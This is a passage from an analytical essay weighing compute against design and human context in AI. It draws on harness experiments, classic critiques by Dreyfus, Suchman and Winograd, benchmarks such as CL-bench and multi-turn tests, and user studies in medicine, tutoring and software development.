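Astra, the better model, gained more points from the better harness than Sol did, but its score rose by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 2.9 for Sol. How much each change contributed again depends on the order in which they are made. Going from Sol in the worse harness to Astra in the better one adds 85 points, of which the harness accounts for 25 if it changes first and 36 if the model changes first. This comparison is imperfect because Sol played the public games and Astra played games that ARC Prize keeps private. Sol's lower score of 7.8% on the official leaderboard suggests that the public games are easier, in which case the table understates what the newer model added.

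The gain on these games can't last, since a future model that scores 99% in the standard harness will have almost nothing left to gain. Astra has also begun to do some of the work a harness designer might otherwise do. In the standard harness, it invented a compact notation for recording the state of a game and its own plans. When researchers let it write code, it built its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is what we would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson, as a general ability takes over work that people used to do by hand.

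Research in more specialised fields suggests that hand-made structure will be harder to remove there. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace systems designed for particular kinds of data, such as tables, proteins and networks of connected points. Researchers often tried describing the data in words, found that this wasn't enough, and then added a specialised component back. In one experiment that Rezaee cites, researchers changed only how they described networks in text, keeping the model, the questions and the networks the same. Accuracy varied by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. An effect this large is hard to dismiss, although Rezaee selected the papers alone, so his review may be less balanced than one with several reviewers.

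A particular harness feature may therefore soon become unnecessary, while the choice of what information to give a model, and in what form, remains important for longer. With Astra, memory raised the score from good to nearly perfect. Most tasks outside games have far more information to choose from.

### Which kind of design gets the credit

In his essay, Su predicted that the future would not lie in better processors or algorithms. Several of the results above support the case for design only if "design" includes better algorithms, which Su grouped with processors.

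| Result | What people designed | What they had to understand about users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformers overtook LSTMs | The network's architecture | Nothing |
| Better text was worth 12 times the compute | Ways to collect and filter text | Nothing beyond what the tests rewarded |
| Some developers got far more from the same compute | Training methods and data, mostly undisclosed | Probably little, since the test was an exam |
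| GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 | Post-training | Something about which answers people prefer |
| Astra improved from 62.7% to 98.6% | Memory in the harness | Nothing, since no user took part |

Most of this design work is engineering. It required an understanding of networks, data and memory, but little study of anyone's purposes or circumstances. InstructGPT is a partial exception because its developers trained it on people's judgements, though these taught it only what people generally like.

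These measurements support a modest version of the priority claim, that good engineering can sometimes improve a system more cheaply than extra compute can. They provide very little evidence about whether understanding human context would do the same. An exam question contains everything a model needs to answer it, and the right answer is the same whoever asks, so being excellent at finding out what a person needs would not raise a model's score on MMLU-Pro or ARC-AGI-3.

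## What it takes to understand a human situation

A request from a colleague, unlike an exam question, almost never contains everything needed to answer it. The human-context claim is about requests like that. Su treats context as missing information that a machine can get by asking. Critics of AI in the 1970s and 1980s had already made the stronger claim that extra information would not be enough. They argued that the hard part is knowing which information matters, and that people learn this by taking part in a life that machines don't share.

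### Knowing what matters

When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI programs stored facts as statements and applied hand-written rules to them. Dreyfus asked how such a program could decide which facts to use. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, its past races and its jockey. But if the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, that could decide the race. His argument goes roughly like this:

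1. Almost any fact could matter in some situation, so a program can't rule any of them out in advance.
2. It can't check them all either, so it needs a rule for picking out the relevant ones.
3. That rule will hold only in some situations, so the program needs a further rule for when to apply it, and so on without end.
4. People avoid this regress because they are already involved in the situation. They have bodies, skills and concerns, which make some things stand out before any rule comes into play.

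A gambler who hears about the quarrel sees at once that it matters, even though no list of racing facts mentions it. Dreyfus concluded that this know-how does not consist of facts, so a longer list could not replace it.

The Cyc project came close to testing this. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to build a database of common-sense facts for other programs to use. According to American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), an opinion article by two computer scientists, Cyc came to hold millions of facts but never made an expert system behave like a human. The article adds that experts often couldn't explain their expertise as rules, and suggests that human intelligence may not be computable at all. That goes much too far, because a program might still learn a skill from examples even when experts can't write down the rules for programmers to copy.

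### The photocopier study

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, watched people use a machine that relied on a plan to interpret what they did. Her *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) describes a prototype help program for a large photocopier. The program asked users what they wanted to copy, selected a plan for that job, and displayed the instructions one step at a time.

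Suchman filmed pairs of first-time users, because two people working together naturally talk about what they are doing. She then wrote out each session in four columns. One held what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and another held the few actions it could detect, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. The other two held what the machine displayed and why its designers had made it display that. Anyone watching the film could hear that a pair was confused, but the machine could not, because it detected only actions such as button presses.

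She found two kinds of trouble. Sometimes users were following the plan correctly but thought they had made a mistake. The program might repeat an instruction because they had another page to copy, whereas a person who repeats an instruction usually means that you got it wrong. At other times users really had made a mistake, but their action happened to fit a step in the plan, so the program continued. The problem surfaced several steps later, when the users could no longer tell what had caused it.

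The designers had assumed that a plan explains what people are doing. Suchman thought people use plans more loosely. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once in the water she responds to the current. People who work together also keep checking that they understand each other, which the copier had too little evidence to do.

Her study covers one prototype and doesn't show how common such failures were. Some of the failures came from poor sensors, and a modern system with a camera and a microphone could pick up a user saying that the second side was blank. But a chatbot that receives only typed words is limited in much the same way as the copier.

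### Water in the refrigerator

Terry Winograd wrote one of the most admired AI programs of the early 1970s, which could discuss and move simulated toy blocks. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, explained why they had given up on that approach. In one example, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant.

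This is true but doesn't help someone who is thirsty. A programmer could add a rule that "water" means drinking water, but the rule would fail when somebody was looking for the source of a damp patch. Winograd and Flores argued that speakers rely on a shared background that nobody can write out in full, because we notice most of it only when something goes wrong. They also saw language as a way of making commitments. A colleague who says "you'll have it by noon" has made a promise and must answer for it, which they believed a computer could not do.

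Winograd and Flores concluded that designers should build tools to help people coordinate with each other. Flores's company sold one, the Coordinator, which had office workers label their messages as requests, promises and so on. Suchman later criticised it for imposing discipline on how colleagues talk. Designers who take human context seriously can evidently still misjudge it.

### Which arguments still apply

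These critics were all writing about programs with hand-written rules. In *Interacting with an Inferred World*, Blackwell argues that machine learning escapes their main objections because it draws on real-world data, including social data, though he worries that it treats people as mere sources of data. He is right that machine learning differs from the programs they criticized, but part of each argument still applies to it.

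| Critics | Problem for hand-written rules | What remains for learned systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dreyfus | No rule can say what matters in every situation | A system may generalise from its examples differently from people |
| Suchman | The program interprets every action through a plan chosen in advance | A system may detect only a small part of what its user says and does |
| Winograd and Flores | Nobody can write out the shared background | A system may know what most people share, but not what two particular colleagues share |

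In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks don't have to be given rules, but pointed out that any set of examples fits many different generalisations. He thought a network would need something like our bodies, needs and desires to choose the generalisations we would. Language models have made this less convincing, because they learned many human ways of grouping things from human writing, without a body. But they can still generalise in ways that surprise us, as Vafa and colleagues found in their study of planetary orbits.

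In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) argues that language models favour the most common expressions, as if what is probable were also appropriate. The title refers to softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities. He thinks datasets of cultural facts won't fix this problem, because culture depends on relationships and occasions. He therefore says we should ask "when is culture?" before asking what it is.

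This is a position paper without experiments. The problem comes more from missing context than from the formula. A model's probabilities depend on the text it has received, so a description of the occasion can make a rare expression the most likely one. Without that description, the model's best prediction is the most common case.

### Jordan's social intelligence

Michael I. Jordan also thinks AI researchers neglect human context, but he doesn't ask for machines that understand each user better. *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025) argues that much human intelligence is social and cultural in origin. Like Farrell and colleagues, Jordan sees a language model as a collective product of the people who wrote its training text. In the abstract for his lecture *An Alternative View on AI* (2024), he attributes intelligence as much to the whole system as to the individual people and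 computers in it. A market, for instance, can produce good decisions that none of its members could make alone.

He illustrates this with mice in a maze that has twice as much food on the left as on the right. A lone mouse should always go left. Real mice go left only about two-thirds of the time, which works better for a group. Suppose there are 90 mice, with 60 portions of food on the left and 30 on the right. If every mouse goes left, 30 go hungry while 30 portions remain uneaten. If two-thirds go left, there is enough for all of them. A researcher who studied one mouse at a time would miss the reason it sometimes goes right.

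Jordan therefore wants to build economic ideas such as prices, incentives and contracts into the algorithms themselves. One of his examples is a regulator that must decide which self-driving vehicles can go on sale. The regulator can test the vehicles, but each company knows things about its own vehicle that it would prefer to hide, and collecting more data doesn't remove that advantage.

Some invented figures show how a contract could help. Suppose approval is worth $400 million to a company, and an unsafe vehicle has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If applying costs $5 million, a company that knows its vehicle is unsafe still expects to gain $15 million (0.05 × 400 − 5). If applying costs $30 million, the same company expects to lose $10 million, while one whose vehicle has a 90% chance of passing expects to gain $330 million. At the higher price, only companies confident in their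 vehicles have a reason to apply. Jordan describes a more sophisticated version, in which companies choose from a menu of prices and payoffs.

A better interface could not do this, because the company can express itself but has a reason not to. Su's consultant can face the same problem, since an employee who thinks he will lose his job for answering honestly won't do so, however good the questions are.

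Jordan's evidence is mostly theory and examples. He describes a music platform that connects musicians, listeners and brands, and pays musicians when a brand uses their songs. More than 1.5 million musicians have signed up, but that figure doesn't measure their earnings, and Jordan sits on the company's board. He also says the way forward is "not merely more data and compute", which doesn't rule out either. His argument is a good reason to study incentives as well as models, but it doesn't show that studying incentives now yields more progress than adding compute.

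### What the Winograd schemas proved

In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test of background knowledge based on one of Winograd's old examples. In a typical item, the test-taker reads that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and must say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The two sentences have the same structure, so grammar doesn't help, but anyone who has packed a bag knows the answer.

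The best program in a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge got 58% right, when guessing would get about half. By 2019 a language model with extra training on similar problems had reached 90%, close to human performance. By then researchers had also built WinoGrande, a much larger set that they filtered to remove items with statistical giveaways. The best model scored 79% on it and people scored 94%. In 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 87.5% for GPT-4. Several people who had worked on the original test, including Davis and Morgenstern, wrote a paper with Marcus called "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge".

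Some of the early success was misleading. A program that always chose the trophy would get one sentence in each pair right but never both. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues scored models on whole pairs, without first training them on similar problems. The popular models of the time did no better than chance.

Still, the later results are good evidence that models can learn much everyday background from text, without anyone listing it. This counts against any version of Dreyfus's argument in which such knowledge requires a body. But a schema has no speaker with a purpose, and its answer is the same for everyone, while the answer to the question about the water depends on whether a thirsty person or a plumber is asking.

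### Requests that arrive in pieces

People rarely put everything relevant into their first message. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models cope with this. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

In one problem, a boy called Jay is making snowballs. The simulated user first asks how long until he is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it has the melting rate will give three hours. Once it has that rate, it should change its answer to five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

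The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. The table gives the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest.

| Task | Original instruction | All the pieces in one message | One piece per message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Querying a database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Giving commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
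| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summarising documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The middle column shows that splitting up the instruction did little harm in itself. But when the pieces came one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks. Laban and Hayashi also describe this as a fall from 90% to 65%, though many of the weaker models scored well below 90% even with complete instructions.

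Running each conversation ten times made it possible to separate ability from reliability. A model's score in its best runs fell by only about 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often do the task, but whether they did depended largely on chance. They tended to guess the missing details, give a full answer too early, and then keep that answer when new information contradicted it. The two reasoning models in the experiment did no better. They wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more guesses.

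Having software repeat the user's earlier instructions helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% with complete instructions and 59.1% when it received them in pieces. Repeating all the earlier pieces in each new message raised the average to 65.3%, and repeating them only once, at the end, raised it to 76.6%. The second method is hard to use in practice because software can't predict which message will be the user's last.

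Laban and Hayashi think real conversations would go worse, since their simulated users never wandered off the subject and always supplied everything in the end. But real users often give several details at once and may object when an early answer is wrong, which could help. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drop may be quite different now.

### Learning from the documents

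Often the missing context is already in a manual, a contract or an old message. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn from such material. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents containing knowledge unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone fleet, and 1,899 tasks based on these documents. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion on that task's checklist, about 17 on average.

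The best of the ten models, GPT-5.1, passed 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the documents, a model passed fewer than 1%, so the tasks depended on them. In one task, a user wanted to send hazardous goods by drone and asked for a command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the manual contained no such command. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the airspace clearance request that the manual required, and didn't specify the drone or the destination.

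These scores make the models look worse than they are. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria but passed only 22.6% of the tasks. If it failed criteria independently of each other, it would pass a 17-item checklist only about 1% of the time (0.76¹⁷). An employee who got three-quarters of the details right might be useful in some jobs, but perhaps not in handling hazardous goods.

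Zhong and colleagues also examined what the models missed. More than half of the criteria concerned local rules, such as a required order of steps or an exact warning phrase. The user's request did not hint at about 77% of these rules, but about 95% could be traced to the documents. Methods for finding relevant passages hardly helped. But when the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to list the rules, its lists covered 94% of those the checklists tested.

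This is very close to the problem Dreyfus described. The model could find and state the rules but didn't identify them as relevant while answering. The remedy would have surprised him, though, because it relied on an explicit list of rules. Zhong and colleagues had the model write out the local rules, draft an answer, check the draft against the rules and correct it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1% and also helped two other models. Lists of rules from the wrong task lowered the score, so extra thinking alone doesn't explain the improvement.

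The 95% figure is weak evidence about ordinary offices, because the benchmark was designed so that its documents contained everything necessary. *CL-bench Life* (2026) gets closer to everyday life with 405 tasks based on group chats, personal notes and activity records. In one, a book club plans a dinner over a long chat, and the model has to work out the final date, the venue and who is coming. GPT-5.4 did best, with 19.3%, and the ten models averaged 13.8%. In group chats, the models often mixed up the participants. The length of the material was not strongly related to success, so a larger memory for text would probably not be enough.

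The marking is again strict, and people would also miss some criteria. The scores come from models older than GPT-6 Astra. But they support the claim about human context better than any exam result does, because models that had done very well in mathematics still struggled to follow a plan for dinner.

### Asking the user

When the documents don't contain the answer, Su recommends asking. In 2025, Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared conversations between people with conversations between people and language models, and found that the models were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification. Shaikh's earlier work suggests that human feedback may be part of the cause, because training on typical preference data made models check their understanding less often.

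Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and 60% of users intend the more common one. A wrong guess wastes 20 minutes of the user's time, while answering a clarifying question takes one minute.

Guess at once: 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes lost on average

Ask first: 1 minute lost

Asking is clearly better here. But a rater who sees only the first reply may prefer a complete answer to a question, especially if the answer fits what the rater meant. The rater never sees the users who meant something else lose 20 minutes. Asking would be the wrong choice if 98% of users meant the same thing, because guessing would lose them only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 minutes on average and the question would waste their time.

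CollabLLM, a method that Shirley Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tries to correct this by scoring each reply on how it affects the rest of the conversation. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The training score depends on how well the task turns out, how much the user has to read and write, and another model's rating of how engaging the exchange is. A question can therefore earn a high score even though it doesn't answer anything.

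The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on writing, coding and mathematics. On average, it did 18.5% better than the methods they compared it with, and satisfaction was also higher in a study with 201 people. On a separate test of ambiguous questions, the model asked for clarification about half the time, far more often than GPT-4o did. But it also asked more unnecessary questions when the meaning was clear.

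This is good evidence that Su's proposed behaviour is useful and that statistical learning can produce it, but it does not show that the model understands people as a consultant does. A simulated user has a fixed goal and answers when asked, whereas real clients may be unsure what they want or may have reasons not to say.

### A request at work

Suppose Priya, a sales manager, writes to an AI assistant on Thursday afternoon: "Can you send me the Hartley numbers before the meeting?" A colleague who has worked with her for two years would hardly notice how much she has left out.

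| What she leaves out | What the colleague knows | Where a system could learn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long before the meeting | Early enough for her to read them | Training |
| Who Hartley is | A hotel chain whose contract ends in December | The client file |
| Which meeting | Friday's review, which has moved from 2 p.m. to 10 a.m. | The calendar and recent messages |
| What format to use | One page, with figures in thousands | Earlier reports |
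| Which numbers | Profit after support costs, because the finance director asked about it last time | The minutes, if anyone wrote it down |
| What she will use them for | She may want to drop the client, to judge by a remark at lunch | Only by asking |

Training covers the expectation in the first row because most offices share it. The next three rows require the kind of work that CL-bench tests. A system could have both the old and new invitations and still prepare the figures for 2 p.m. More compute might well improve its use of these documents, but it could not supply a remark that nobody recorded.

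The other answers depend on Priya's purpose. If she is thinking of dropping Hartley, last year's total sales would be misleading, because they leave out the cost of supporting the client. The assistant could ask whether she is deciding on the renewal and, if so, show profit after support costs. This is better than asking "Which numbers do you want?", which leaves her to choose the figures herself. To ask about the renewal, the assistant must already know what managers use such figures for, which it can learn from training.

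Priya might not answer frankly, because a rumour that she plans to drop the client could reach Hartley. The colleague could tell from her hesitation that he should prepare both sets of figures and say nothing. An assistant that receives only her typed reply would miss the hesitation, much as Suchman's photocopier could not detect what its users were saying.

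## What people achieve when they use the systems

An assistant could find the right Hartley figures and still not help Priya, because she might misread or disbelieve them. What a person achieves with a system depends on what they tell it, how well it answers, and what they do with the answer. Benchmarks mostly measure how well the system answers, while experiments with real users measure all three together. In these experiments, people often do much worse than we would expect from the model's scores.

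### Where medical advice gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible causes and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

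The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation between model and participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

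The control group, who had no language model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that model users had. If a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used them chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The first drop in the table averages 26 percentage points, largely because people left out necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message was incomplete, and users mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second drop, which averages at least 34 points, occurred when the model named a relevant condition but the participant didn't include it in the final answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of their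 suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they chose hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

Su's remedy, asking the user more questions, would reduce only the first drop. To reduce the second, a designer would have to help people judge the answers, perhaps by having the model mark the most urgent condition and list what would rule it out. Some failures came from the model, not the user. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

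The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and did poorly on different scenarios. The multi-turn tests by Laban and Hayashi also used simulated users, so their results may not hold for real people.

The experiment ran between August and October 2024, so its models are now old, and none of them was a reasoning model. The participants were reading about an illness they did not have. Newer models may well do better with real patients, but extra medical knowledge could have added only about five points to the models' own average of 94.9%, so most of the improvement would have to come from better interviewing and clearer explanations.

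### When a person and an AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues had already found something similar across a much wider range of tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks. Combinations did better at creating content, although few of the experiments tested this.

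The result also depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI usually helped when the people were better, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. Two of the experiments show this difference.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | If the person always made the right choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
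| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column is calculated, not measured, and assumes that the two partners' mistakes are unrelated and that the person always knows whose answer to use. The pair then fails only when both are wrong, which for the hotel reviews happens 0.45 × 0.27 = 12% of the time. The people identifying birds came close to this calculated limit, while the people judging reviews would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. A likely explanation is that people who know a subject can recognise the AI's mistakes in it.

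Most of these experiments used AI much simpler than today's language models, and the average covers very different tasks. They are evidence that the outcome depends on who is more capable, but weaker evidence of how large the loss would be today.

### One model, two tutors

To find out what an interface contributes, researchers need to keep the model the same and change how people use it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised with or without AI, and then everyone took an exam without it.

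Both versions of the AI used GPT-4. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, so a student could ask it for the answer. The researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem, along with teachers' advice on common mistakes and how to respond to them. They also instructed the model to give hints without revealing the answer.

| | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
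| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Little or no difference |

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm to learning seen with the other design. It does not claim that GPT Tutor's students learned more than students without AI, even though their practice grades more than doubled. Practice grades are a poor measure of learning when a machine can do some of the work.

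Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. A company that relied on practice results and user satisfaction would therefore not have noticed that GPT Base was doing harm.

The researchers think students used GPT Base as a crutch. But GPT Base got the problems wrong about half the time, which GPT Tutor avoided because it had the teachers' solutions. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of withholding answers from the benefit of giving the model better information. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but students could also copy its answers more reliably. The harm may persist with models newer than GPT-4, since FutureEd reports similar evidence from "Faster Completion, Less Learning", a June 2026 working paper that hasn't been peer-reviewed.

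Designing GPT Tutor required knowing the mistakes students make, so the experiment is much better evidence for Su's kind of design than the harness results are.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge what AI does for them in work they know very well. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) recruited 16 programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. When the programmers used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the Cursor editor.

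The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. After the study, they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code. They also said it didn't use important unwritten knowledge about the project. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew better. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as tentative because the study examined 21 possible factors in a small sample. Still, the explanations fit the human-context claim fairly well. The programmers had years of knowledge about what their project needed, and explaining enough of it to the AI may have taken longer than doing the work.

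METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 others. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, and the plausible range for the returning programmers ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR also thinks the experiment probably underestimated the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting problems that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others.

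METR's estimate for the original group went from a 19% increase in time to an 18% reduction. METR reports the reduction as a "speedup of −18%", and the minus sign is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, describes the estimate as essentially unchanged.

### Doubling the output of a company

Studies of a few hours' work on one task may not show what happens when an organisation adopts AI everywhere. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally checks before it becomes part of the product.

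They reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. But the total had been rising for other reasons too. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month, and estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave average increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think those methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

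The increase was small at first and grew as developers used AI more. This could mean that working well with AI takes months to learn, or that productive developers used it more. The models also improved throughout the period, and the researchers couldn't separate that effect from the effect of experience.

The gain can't be credited to human skill alone, because the company also paid for much more computation. Spending on Claude Code, one of its two main AI tools, rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same months, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

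In He's study, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. METR's programmers had also worked on old, complicated projects. Unwritten knowledge probably matters more in such projects, but the newer projects in He's study also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

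The extra work went to reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but an undone change is only the most obvious kind of failure. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from the vendor Faros AI, in which review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than individual output.

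### From code to software that people use

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the gains through to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended.

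| Output | Compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved changes to code ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits therefore led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with the idea of a weak link. Each stage combines what AI produces with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. If both inputs matter equally, a simple formula with this elasticity is

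output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work AI supplies and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A alone raises output by 21%. Even unlimited A would raise it by only 26%, because people would still be doing the same amount of reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. Doubling both A and H would double output.

People don't seem to have used much more software as a result. The number of new applications has risen on most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not increased on any of them. The new applications may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

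The weak-link explanation is persuasive, but the study didn't observe people causing each delay. Counting lines of code is also a very generous way to measure the initial gain, because AI tends to write long code, so the fall from 17.3 to 1.3 partly reflects how little an extra line adds.

### Where users meet the errors

Joshua Gans, an economist, offers a reason why people can have more trouble with AI than its average scores suggest. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to the supports of a bridge. Answers are reliable near a support and less reliable in the middle of a long gap. Suppose that half the gaps are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance over the long gaps, so the average gap she experiences is

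0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If she can accept gaps of up to 6 metres on average, the bridge seems safe for her by the engineer's figure but unsafe from her own experience. Gans argues that users are overexposed to a model's weak spots in the same way. His argument doesn't establish the separate claim that models fail where people most need help.

The calculation assumes that people's questions are spread evenly along the bridge. But models learn most about the subjects people write about most, and people probably ask about those subjects more often too. If 80% of the questions concerned the short gaps, the average would be only 3.2 metres, and users would find the model more reliable than they would expect from its benchmark score. In another version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans avoids this problem with a narrower condition, which is that an organisation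 does worse than the benchmark when the tasks it does most are the ones the system handles worst.

Both papers are theoretical, but they imply that a design with accurate warnings can make the same model far more useful, because a user who can see the supports can walk over the 2-metre gaps and avoid the others. Bean's participants had no such help and apparently judged answers by other signs. One mentioned that the AI "seemed pretty confident". In an experiment with 577 people, Anthis, Cha and colleagues, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, confirmed that people relied less on an AI tool after seeing it make more errors. That is sensible, but a general loss of trust also makes people avoid safe gaps.

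### Whether better models remove the problem

Gans's bridge also illustrates the best reply to all this evidence. If developers double the number of supports, the gaps shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the user can cross anywhere without knowing where the supports are. Good warnings help most when a model is useful for some tasks but too unreliable to trust blindly, and help less once it becomes reliable enough for nearly everything its users do.

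The evidence from programming supports this reply to some extent. METR's results improved between the two experiments, and Demirer and colleagues found larger gains with each new generation of tools. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Epoch AI points out that such estimates are generally difficult because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. For example, a task that AI makes ten times faster may be one that nobody would otherwise have done.

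None of this shows that better models will solve the problem in medicine, where the failure was mainly in the exchange between model and user. Finding out requires testing them with people.

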